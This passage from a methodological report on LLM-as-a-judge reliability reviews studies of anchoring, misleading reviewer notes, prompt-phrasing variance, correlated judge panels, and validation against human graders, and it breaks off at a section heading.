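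At baseline, the judges called most of the refusals to answer MT-Bench questions unsafe, although the questions are ordinary and refusing to answer one is unhelpful but hardly dangerous. The prompt never defined "unsafe", so the judges seem to have used it partly to mean "bad". This may explain the effect, since a passage about safety audits or retraining could then change which kinds of badness counted. A rubric that defines "unsafe" would give judges less freedom to interpret the word, but nobody has tested whether it would remove the effect.

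### Showing the judge an earlier score

An earlier score is a more direct hint than a consequence, because it suggests what the next score might be. Psychologists call the influence of such a number anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In each call, the judge saw either no history, a statement that the text was a revision, or an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. They made 100 calls for every combination of judge, text, condition and temperature, 192,000 in all.

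The table compares the full block with no history. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
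| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.00) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | +4.2 |

The last two changes in pass rate are statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, however, an irrelevant number and the few words around it caused more than a fifth of texts to lose their pass.

It is less clear which part of the block did this. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's scores dropped from mostly 5s to 4s whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the presence of a failing score seemed to matter more than its value. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched block with an irrelevant number, which would have served the same purpose as a neutral sentence. All the earlier scores were also failing, so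 the study can't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next.

A team that asks for a second score usually wants an independent opinion, and a judge that has seen the first score can't provide one. The judges' response to the earlier score was arguably sensible, because they had no indication that it was random, and a person who learned that a colleague had failed a text might reasonably look harder for faults.

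Another test used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those mistakes without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when it could see it. On the other 219 messages, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

Two prompt changes gave mixed results. One warned the judge to disregard any earlier scores, and the other required it to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the earlier score lowered its average rating by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with the separate analysis. On the 219 messages, however, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy.

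The warning also changed scores when there was no history to disregard. On the summary, it raised the average from 4.25 to 4.50 without the history and from 3.82 to 4.04 with it, so the gap between the two conditions hardly changed. An evaluator who looked only at the scores given with the history might conclude that the warning had halved the history's effect. A remedy for the effect of context therefore needs testing both with and without the context.

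### Telling the judge what someone else concluded

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such hints sway judges that can check facts for themselves. Its four judges could run code, query databases or search the web to check an agent's work. The researchers first took the majority of three verdicts on each piece of work. They then added a note in which an expert claimed the opposite of the majority verdict, and took the majority of three more verdicts. Deterministic checks supplied the correct answers.

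Misleading notes overturned between 11% and 38% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge. The study doesn't subtract the changes that three more runs without a note would have produced, so a little of this effect may be noise. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without notes, but the least accurate when the researchers put misleading notes on the verdicts it had got right.

To find out what about a note changes a judge's marks, Brown and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark which faults from a fixed list were present in failed attempts, with and without a note. They measured the share of faults left unmarked without the note that the judge marked with it. For example, if a judge marks two of ten faults without a note and six with one, the effect is four out of a possible eight, or 50%.

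Telling the judge in a note that the faults were present had an effect of 46% to 65%, while asking it to check for the same faults had an effect of 22% to 24%. Confident wording influenced the judge more than hedged wording, and a claim attributed to an expert influenced it more than one attributed to another LLM judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length. This comparison, a kind of control that the study of consequences lacked, suggests that the asserted conclusion accounted for most of the effect.

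This part of the study used one judge and had no correct answers for the individual faults, so some of the newly marked faults may have been real. Asking the judge to check also had some effect, perhaps because naming a fault draws attention to it.

### Why the judge's explanation is weak evidence

A judge's written reasoning sometimes reveals that something irrelevant influenced its verdict. In one of Brown and colleagues' cases, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 database records correctly and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it marked the work as failed because it deferred to the expert.

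In other cases the judge's reasoning shows no sign of the influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, for example dating one 1950 and the other 2025, and then swapped the labels. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first of two stories 71 percentage points more often when that story had the newer date, and never mentioned the dates in its reasons. A date might reasonably matter for a factual answer, which can become outdated, but it is hard to see why it should matter for a story.

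Judges that often mentioned the label were still influenced by it. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, yet their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The judges in this study are old models and gave only a short reason with each choice, so a model that reasons at length first might mention the label more often.

Gupta and colleagues looked for such disclosures in the longer reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before its verdict, searching for words related to retraining, removal, deployment and stakes. They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and conclude that the influence is invisible in the reasoning.

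The result is suspiciously clean because the search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which a model could easily use when discussing a harmful response, whether or not it was thinking about its instructions. Thousands of traces should contain at least a few accidental matches, so the search may not have worked properly. The researchers don't report testing it on reasoning known to contain the words, which would have shown whether it worked. Their detailed tables also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments.

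A working search would still prove little, because a judge can refer to the stakes in words that aren't on the list, or be influenced without mentioning them. The explanation also may not describe how the judge reached its verdict. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) challenged judges after they had decided, and found that those that reversed their verdicts often gave new justifications that had little in common with the old ones. Written reasoning is useful for finding things to test, such as a note that a judge openly defers to. But to establish whether a piece of context affects the verdict, an evaluator has to remove it and compare the results.

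### Deciding what to pass on

It is safest to give the judge only the information needed to apply the rubric. The evaluator can remove anything from the prompt that no criterion uses. Most judging prompts can leave out who wrote the text, what the result is for and what will happen to the model. If the stakes call for a stricter standard, the rubric should state it. For example, "Fail any answer that gives a dose without an age limit" is much clearer than a warning that millions of people will rely on the answers.

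The judge should not see earlier verdicts either. In a revision loop, each draft can go to the judge in a new conversation without scores from previous rounds, while ordinary software keeps the history and decides when to stop. Similarly, when a stronger model rechecks a cheaper one, it should judge without seeing the cheaper model's label, and software can then compare the two labels.

If some context has to remain, it should be the same for every system under comparison. If one system's answers are first drafts, while another's have been through a revision loop and are shown with their old failing scores, a judge like Claude 4.5 Sonnet could score the second system more than half a point lower for reasons unrelated to quality. Even identical context doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In the study of consequences, borderline answers tended to shift more than clear ones, so a lenient context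 would help a system that produces many borderline answers more than one that produces few.

### When context should count

Some information belongs in the prompt because the right verdict depends on it. For example, whether an answer is clear depends on who is reading it. The rubric should then specify which criterion this information affects, as in "Judge clarity for the reader described below, but judge accuracy the same way for every reader". The evaluator can test whether the judge follows this instruction by changing the reader from a nurse to a child. Clarity scores should change for technical answers, but accuracy scores should stay within the repeat baseline.

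Factual records are harder to handle, because a judge may need them but rely on them too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave four judges a record to help them decide whether documents were up to date. When the record had a gap, the judges missed faults that they could otherwise catch from the texts. After a warning that the record might be incomplete, three judges caught most or all of those faults again, but their false alarms also rose to about their level without a record. They seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing both. The result is tentative, because the test used only 24 pairs of documents and one version of each warning, but it suggests that completing the record is better than warning the judge about it.

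In Brown and colleagues' study, reviewers' notes that contradicted a judge's mistakes also sometimes led the judge to correct them, and about a third of these corrections came from the judge investigating better. In one case, a judge couldn't open a web page listing a director's favourite films, so it assumed that the agent had reported the list correctly. After reading in a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw that one of the films the agent had reported wasn't on it.

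Telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews removes much of this benefit. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, one such instruction reduced the share of correct verdicts the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but also reduced the share of mistakes the note corrected from 30% to 12%. The researchers therefore argue for judges that credit a note only when their own evidence supports it, but none of the four remedies they tried achieved this.

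Until a judge can do that reliably, an evaluator can give it the reviewer's question without the conclusion. "Check whether every film appears on the published list" gives the judge something to investigate, and requests like this changed Sonnet 4.6's judgments less than assertions did. The evaluator can also record a verdict before showing the judge the note, then accept a revised verdict only if the judge cites new evidence that a person or a program can confirm. Nobody seems to have tested whether either approach keeps the useful corrections, so it would be sensible to try them first on cases with known answers, including some where the reviewer was wrong.

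## Averaging over prompts, runs and judges

A judge's scores will depend somewhat on wording and chance even after an evaluator has tightened the rubric and removed irrelevant context. Averaging several scores for the same text can reduce this variation, but only the part that differs between calls. Repeating one prompt averages out chance, while using several prompts also averages out some of the effect of wording.

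### Splitting the variation

A simple model treats a score as a sum of separate parts:

score = average + text + phrasing + judge + run

The text part of a score is what the evaluator wants to measure. The phrasing part is how much a particular wording moves the score, and the judge part is how much one model's scores differ from other models'. The run part varies between runs of the same judge on the same prompt.

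A prompt's phrasing can shift every score equally, or it can raise the scores of some texts and lower those of others. Statisticians call the second effect an interaction between text and phrasing, and a change in the meaning or weight of a criterion would show up as this kind of effect.

To estimate the parts, an evaluator has the judge score every text at least twice under every phrasing. With two runs, half the average squared difference between their scores gives the run variance. After allowing for run noise, differences between the phrasings' average scores show the uniform shift, and the remaining variation is the interaction. Repeating the procedure with other models gives the judge part.

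In this invented example, the phrasing variance is 0.09, including the shift and the interaction, and the run variance is 0.04. The variances of independent errors add, and averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n.

| Scores averaged | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.130 | 0.36 |
| Five runs of one prompt | 0.09 + 0.04/5 = 0.098 | 0.31 |
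| Five prompts, one run each | 0.09/5 + 0.04/5 = 0.026 | 0.16 |
| Five prompts, five runs each | 0.09/5 + 0.04/25 = 0.020 | 0.14 |

The second and third options both take five calls, but varying the prompt reduces the standard deviation far more. Repeating a single prompt can never bring the standard deviation below 0.30, because every run includes the same phrasing error.

The same applies to the judge. If the choice of model adds a variance of 0.06, averaging over five prompts given to one model leaves a total variance of 0.086, or a standard deviation of 0.29. Averaging over five models with a different prompt each would reduce the standard deviation to 0.19.

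These calculations assume that the errors are independent and average out to zero, which may not be true for paraphrases of a single template. If the five phrasing errors have a correlation of 0.5, the phrasing variance falls only to 0.054, and the standard deviation for five prompts is 0.25 instead of 0.16. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the prompts share, so a judge that favours long answers under every wording will still favour them in the average.

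### When the prompts apply different criteria

The main objection to averaging over prompts is that it treats every difference between their results as error around the right answer. If the prompts lead the judge to apply different criteria, the average mixes those criteria and may not reflect the standard the rubric's author intended.

In the invented example at the start of this report, answer A won under one prompt, and answer B won under another that gave accuracy less weight and brevity more. Averaging the two prompts' scores gives A 4.0 and B 4.2, the same scores as a single prompt with weights of 0.6 on accuracy, 0.2 on clarity and 0.2 on brevity. If the author wanted the first prompt's weights, the wrong answer has the higher average, and more runs would only make that result more stable.

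The mixture is acceptable if the author considers both sets of weights reasonable and has no grounds for choosing between them. It is also acceptable if the prompts differ only in effects unrelated to the criteria, which is the reason for averaging the two directions of a score scale.

A third case is an evaluation meant to represent several audiences, but here an average can hide a poor result for one of them. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate answers as 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. They trained a statistical model to predict these ratings from the scores of ten LLM judges. This model explained 69.5% of the variation in the personas' average rating, but only 44.2% of the variation in the child's. The ratings came from a language model rather than people,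 so the child's figure may partly reflect erratic ratings.

If any prompt variant contradicts the intended standard, the evaluator should fix it before averaging. Suppose four prompts tell the judge to fail a medical answer that gives a dose without an age limit, and a fifth omits that requirement. Including the fifth prompt weakens a rule that the author meant to be mandatory. Training a judge for consistency doesn't solve this either, because someone still has to decide which verdict it should consistently give.

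To find such variants, the evaluator can run each one on about a dozen texts whose correct verdict is clear under the intended criteria, then rewrite or drop any that repeatedly produce the wrong verdict. The evaluator can also read the texts on which the remaining variants disagree most. If the disagreements follow a pattern, such as shorter answers always winning under one prompt, the criteria probably differ between prompts.

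### How many phrasings to test

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, explains why repeated runs of one prompt can't show how much scores depend on its wording. In a small pilot, a judge scored 20 responses twice with the same prompt and gave each response the same score both times. A reliability coefficient computed from those runs would be a perfect 1, even if the scores were wrong or would have changed a lot under another wording.

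Zhu proposes scoring 210 responses under three phrasings of the instruction, with the checklist unchanged. The design has only been simulated, so it hasn't yet measured phrasing variance for any real judge. The average estimate across 200 simulated studies matched the true variance, even for a judge with no random variation.

Individual studies were much less accurate. When the true phrasing variance was 0.175, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, so a single study could easily find almost no phrasing variance or twice the true amount. Three phrasings provide only three examples of how wording can shift the scores, however many responses are judged. For normally distributed effects, the typical error of the estimate is about √(2 / (R − 1)) times the true variance, where R is the number of phrasings. The error is therefore about 100% of the true variance with three phrasings, 71%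 with five and 50% with nine.

Zhu's design also has only one run per phrasing, so it can't separate the interaction from noise between runs. An evaluator who wants to know whether the criteria have changed needs to run each phrasing a second time.

### Why a high reliability coefficient can mislead

Classical test theory, the traditional statistical theory of exams, defines reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people tested. For an LLM judge, those are differences between texts. In the invented example, if the text variance is 1.00, the reliability of one call is 1.00 / 1.13, or 0.88. If the texts are more alike, with a variance of 0.25, reliability falls to 0.25 / 0.38, or 0.66, even though the judge's errors are the same size.

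Zhu shows how far this can go with KR-20, a common reliability coefficient for checklists with yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of responses that pass item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when responses that pass one item tend to pass the others too, and its formula does not use the correct answers.

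Zhu constructed short science answers with known correct verdicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked them against ten-item checklists. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge got 4.72% of the items wrong, but the KR-20 of its verdicts was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for the correct verdicts. The close match is partly a coincidence, but it shows that KR-20 can't be used to distinguish an imperfect judge from a perfect one.

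Simulations then varied the judge's error rate and how much the answers differed in the number of items they satisfied. The table gives the average KR-20.

| Spread of the answers | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

A judge that gets a fifth of the items wrong on the most varied answers has a higher KR-20 than a perfect judge on the least varied ones. Comparing two judges on the same answers avoids this problem, but errors can also raise KR-20 when they occur together in the same answers, as Claude Haiku's tended to. If its errors had been independent, its KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. A judge that credits fluent answers with every item on the checklist could therefore look more reliable because of its bias.

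Zhu makes a similar objection to the item response theory study of prompt changes, which treats reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. The study varies the prompt, but its reliability coefficient still depends on how much the scored texts differ. A variance such as 0.09 for phrasing is easier to interpret, because it gives the size of the error in score points and doesn't shrink just because the texts are more varied.

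### Nine judges, about two votes

A panel of several models averages out errors specific to one model, but models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often this happens with nine judges from seven developers. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

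If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent judges that would give the same precision as a panel of k judges is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But an evaluator needs correct answers to identify the best judge, and without them a panel may be safer than picking one model at random. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

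Choosing models from different companies didn't make the judges independent. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt for the whole panel left the effective number of independent votes at 2.17, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes.

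Nine effective votes is too high a standard for comparison, because some sentences are harder than others and this alone makes errors correlate. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the human answers to each item. The labels were drawn independently, but these panels still had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The LLM panel is still clearly worse, but shared difficulty probably explains part of its shortfall.

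The tasks were all classifications or choices between two answers, so the number of effective votes may differ for rubric scores. An evaluator can compute that number from a sample of texts with human verdicts, keeping all the verdicts on each text together when calculating confidence intervals.

### Choosing and weighting the judges

Some panels try to improve on a simple vote by estimating which judges are most reliable. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Jury-on-Demand, which starts with ten judges. For each judge, a statistical model uses features of the text, such as length and topic, to predict whether the judge's score will match a human score. The system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability for that text and averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability.

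On a test of whether answers were supported by their sources, Jury-on-Demand, which chooses judges separately for each text, had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human scores. The best single judge reached 0.63, and a plain average of all ten judges reached 0.58. Fixed weights fitted by regression reached 0.65, so choosing judges for each text improved only slightly on fixed weights.

The researchers also tried a second prompt that omitted the list of valid scores. Individual judges' scores changed by one point on roughly 30% of the texts, but the researchers call the system "highly robust" to prompt changes, citing the fact that on average 3.5 of the 4 judges selected for a text stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores under the two prompts either both matched the human score or both missed it on 439 of 495 texts.

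This evidence is weaker than the claim. A score can move from one wrong value to another and still count as stable. The researchers say that the panel's final scores hardly changed, but they give no figure for this, and they retrained the reliability models on the new prompt's scores. A team that changed its prompt without retraining might see a larger effect. But the test did not rerun the same prompt as a baseline, so some of the 30% may be ordinary variation between runs.

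Sprejer and colleagues gave each of ten judges a different rubric, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. Their system deliberately combines different criteria, much like reweighting one judge's scores for separate attributes. The learned combination explained 57.8% of the variation in the simulated ratings, compared with 49.8% for the plain average. A linear rescaling of simple scores reached 54.4%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from putting the judges' scores on the right scale.

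To test sensitivity to the rubric, the researchers artificially altered the judges' scores, for example by making them harsher or pushing them towards the middle. The plain average explained up to 40% less of the variation than before, while the learned combinations held up well. But the alterations did not change how each judge ranked the texts, so the test covers changes in strictness and use of the scale, but not a rewording that makes a judge prefer different texts.

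### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

A deployment at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, shows that it can be difficult to separate the benefit of repeated runs from a change of criteria. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe 21 automated checks, each an LLM judge that looks for one kind of failure in the tools' output. Analysts review the flagged texts, but most flags had come to be false alarms. A second LLM judge reviewed 140,000 flags and confirmed only 6% of them.

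The team ran most checks three to five times and flagged a text only if every run failed it. It also chose a judge model for each check separately and softened most of the rubrics. After these changes, flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that were real, rose from 0.6% to 49%. The checks also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of obvious failures.

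Flagging a text only when every run fails it is different from averaging the runs. The table shows the chance that a check flags a text, given the chance that a single run fails it.

| One run | Majority of five runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A majority vote mostly removes the effect of chance. Requiring unanimity also raises the threshold for failing a text, so a text that a single run would fail 60% of the time usually passes. That suits MagicSchool, whose checks run after the fact and feed a review queue, but the researchers warn against using the rule for front-line moderation. As the last row shows, neither method can remove a false alarm that the judge raises every time.

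The softened rubrics explicitly changed the criteria. The old check for flattery failed a response with three or more phrases of excessive praise close together. The new one fails a response only if it has at least five, and the praise is obvious on a first reading and visibly displaces educational content. A response with four such phrases could therefore fail the old check but pass the new one.

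### How much came from repetition

The researchers did not test every combination of the three changes, so their evidence is partial. For three checks, they increased the runs from one to three without changing the rubric, and flags fell by about 40% on average. Across all 21 checks, the full set of changes cut flags by 98%. Five of the final checks use only one run, so repetition can't explain their improvement. One of these, for reading level, went from flagging 11.28% of cases to none, though its judge model changed along with its rubric.

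Rohlfs and colleagues conclude from their records that the rubric edits caused most of the drop in flags, and the individual results make this plausible. The checks for shallow answers and AI-style writing produced about 61% of the original flags. Both kept the same judge model and gained a rule that the fault must dominate the response. The flag rate fell from 54.71% to 0.12% for shallow answers and from 43.71% to 0.04% for AI-style writing. These checks also moved to five and four runs, respectively, so repetition may have contributed.

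Rubric softening doesn't explain everything either. The check for incomplete answers received none of the three standard softening edits, but its flag rate fell from 3.51% to 0.81% after the model changed and the check moved to five runs.

Requiring unanimity can't explain the increase in real failures from 24 to 43, because it can only remove flags. New judge models may explain it, and so may the stricter wording that the team added to nine checks for some important failures. The two audits also used different methods. People reviewed all 88 later flags, but fixed rules decided some of the original 4,002. If the auditors applied the softened definitions to the original flags, some of those flags counted as false alarms only because the definitions had changed.

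The team also tuned the checks on the cases it used to report results, so precision may be lower on new material. The separate set contains only obvious failures, so the team can't use it to measure how many moderate failures the checks now miss.

A team making similar changes could separate their effects by keeping the judge model fixed and testing the old and new rubrics on the same texts, each with a single run and with repeated runs. People should first label the texts under both definitions of failure. The results would then show how many flags disappeared because the judge became more consistent, and how many because the team no longer counted the fault as a failure.

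## Checking the judge against people and reporting the result

Evaluators usually check an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of texts. The Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples and advises developers not to trust a judge until it consistently agrees with those ratings. This comparison catches a judge that is often wrong but can easily miss criteria that change with the prompt's wording.

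### Equal accuracy, different criteria

In this invented example, people marked 100 answers as pass or fail, and a judge marked the same answers under two wordings of its prompt. People passed every answer in the first three rows and failed every answer in the fourth.

| Kind of answer | Answers | Correct under prompt 1 | Correct under prompt 2 | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and brief | 40 | 38 | 38 | 0 |
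| Accurate but long | 15 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Brief, with a trivial error | 15 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Seriously wrong | 30 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 85 | 20 |

The judge agrees with people on 85 answers under each prompt, but its verdicts differ between the prompts on 20 answers. Prompt 1 makes it harsh on trivial errors and prompt 2 makes it harsh on length, and the two effects cancel out in the total. The pass rate doesn't reveal the difference, because the judge passes 57 answers under each prompt. Chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) is also the same, at 0.68. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two accuracy figures on the same items, doesn't detect the difference either, because it compares the number of answers the judge gets right only under prompt 1 with the number it gets right only under prompt 2, and both are 10.

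A judge can be right on 85% of pass-or-fail items under each of two prompts and still give different verdicts on up to 30% of the items. Only an item-by-item comparison reveals these changes, as with Yorke's rerun of Arena-Hard.

The difference starts to matter when the material changes. Suppose a new system writes longer answers. Out of 100, 20 are accurate and brief, 45 are accurate but long, 5 are brief with a trivial error, and 30 are seriously wrong. If the judge is as accurate on each kind as before, it will be right on about 91% of these answers under prompt 1 but only 65% under prompt 2. Research from February 2026 found that edits to a rubric can shift a judge's preferences on other material without reducing its agreement with a benchmark.

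The validation texts may also contain no cases where the criteria lead to different verdicts. Without the two middle rows, the judge would give the same verdicts under both prompts and be right on 67 of 70 answers. Small samples often miss such cases. If 5% of answers are of a particular kind, a random sample of 30 contains only 1.5 of them on average and has a 21% chance of containing none.

### Correcting a pass rate

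If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to correct the pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the fact that a judge's mistakes distort the rate in a predictable way. If θ is the true share of good answers, s is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f is the share of bad answers that it passes, then

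pass rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

In one of their examples, s is 0.9 and f is 0.3. The judge then gives a 42% pass rate to a system with 20% good answers, and an 84% pass rate to one with 90% good answers. Solving for θ gives the corrected rate, (pass rate − f) / (s − f).

The correction works only if s and f stay the same. In the invented example, the judge passes 80% of the good answers and 3.3% of the bad ones under both prompts. On the system with longer answers, the judge passes about 37% of answers under prompt 2, which the formula corrects to 43%, but people would pass 70%. The correction fails because many more of the good answers are long, so the judge now passes only 51% of the good ones.

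Labels from several systems offer some protection. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a correction fitted on five human-labelled datasets. Its largest error was 1.2%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote of judges, but the labelling took about 200 hours.

### Which texts people should label

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends validating judges against human judgments on a representative sample. NAAIMES is a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A representative sample is right for estimating how often a judge errs, but it may contain few of the texts that would reveal a change in the judge's criteria.

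An evaluator can add a second sample to find those texts. The judge first marks a large pool of unlabelled texts under every prompt variant, and people then label some of the texts on which the variants disagree. Suppose the variants disagree on 12% of 2,000 texts, and people label 60 of the disputed texts and 60 of the others. With its main prompt, the judge is right on 33 of the disputed texts and 57 of the others. Its estimated accuracy on the whole pool is 0.12 × 55% + 0.88 × 95%, or about 90%. Despite this high overall accuracy, the judge does little better than chance on the disputed texts.

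The evaluator should also set some labelled texts aside while revising the judge prompt. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result.

### When people's standards move

All of these checks depend on people applying the same standard throughout. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people's criteria may change as they grade, which they called "criteria drift".

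The researchers watched nine practitioners who had built products with language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence. Thinking aloud as they worked, the participants had up to 40 minutes to grade these outputs as good or bad, choose criteria, and turn the criteria into automatic checks with a tool called EvalGen.

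Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Participants also used the same words for different standards. Two had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while the other wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol.

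This is good evidence that drift occurs, but the study can't show how much it affects a typical evaluation. It used one short task and few participants, who were recruited through a post about this problem. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. That is plausible, but 40-minute sessions can't test it.

The participants relaxed the standard from "all" to "most" to fit what the model produced, which is a particular concern when an evaluator compares systems. People who had seen a better model's outputs first might have kept the stricter rule. Mixing the systems' outputs in random order keeps one system from benefiting from a later, more lenient standard.

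After they finish labeling, people can also relabel some of their earliest texts to measure how consistent their own labels are. If they change 8 of 50 labels, they agree with themselves 84% of the time, so a judge that matches the early labels 85% of the time may be doing about as well as can be expected. If they have changed the rubric, they should relabel every text under the final version.

Later guidance treats this kind of revision as normal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* describes refining each question together with its marking guidance, typically over two or three rounds. NAAIMES allows evaluators to revise a rubric after seeing early outputs, but asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Experts can still disagree when the written standard is settled.

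### Three examiners and a missing citation

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges scored 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. The examiners and LLMs received the same question, official grading regulation, model answer and candidate's answer.

The regulation bases scores on both whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer scores 0 to 1 if its reasoning is "unusable", 5 to 6 if it is "acceptable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good". Three candidates reached the correct answer to one question without citing section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which the model answer treats as decisive. The regulation doesn't specify how serious this omission is.

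| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The raters agreed on what the candidates had written. The three LLM judges mentioned the missing section in every justification, and the examiners noticed the omission too. Examiner A considered it decisive, while B and C gave credit for reasoning that covered the same points without naming the section.

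These three answers account for most of the examiners' disagreement. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, the examiners scored 0.36 on all 15 answers and 0.73 without these three. The three LLM judges scored 0.77 with the three answers and 0.79 without them. The LLM judges agree more closely than the examiners on a question that the regulation leaves open, which an evaluator who saw only the scores for all 15 answers might mistake for better grading.

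Averaging the examiners' scores would make the problem worse. Their average for the first answer is 5.3, so a judge that gives it 5.5 looks almost perfect, even though no examiner considered the reasoning merely "acceptable".

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that LLM judges converge on the majority's reading and miss examiner A's. They count 22 of the 26 judges on the majority's side because those judges gave the three answers an average score of at least 5. But 5 is the bottom of the "acceptable" range, and only 16 judges averaged between 6 and 8, the range that B and C used. Some of the others seem to have taken a middle position that no examiner held. The evidence for A's reading is thin, since it comes from one examiner and one omission. The researchers deliberately held no discussion between the examiners before grading, so the study can't show whether the examiners would have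 agreed on a rule.

Their warning about choosing judges still holds. If an evaluator picks the judge that agrees most with a panel, the panel's majority decides every question the rubric leaves open, and the gaps in the rubric can go unnoticed.

### A faulty judge or an unfinished criterion

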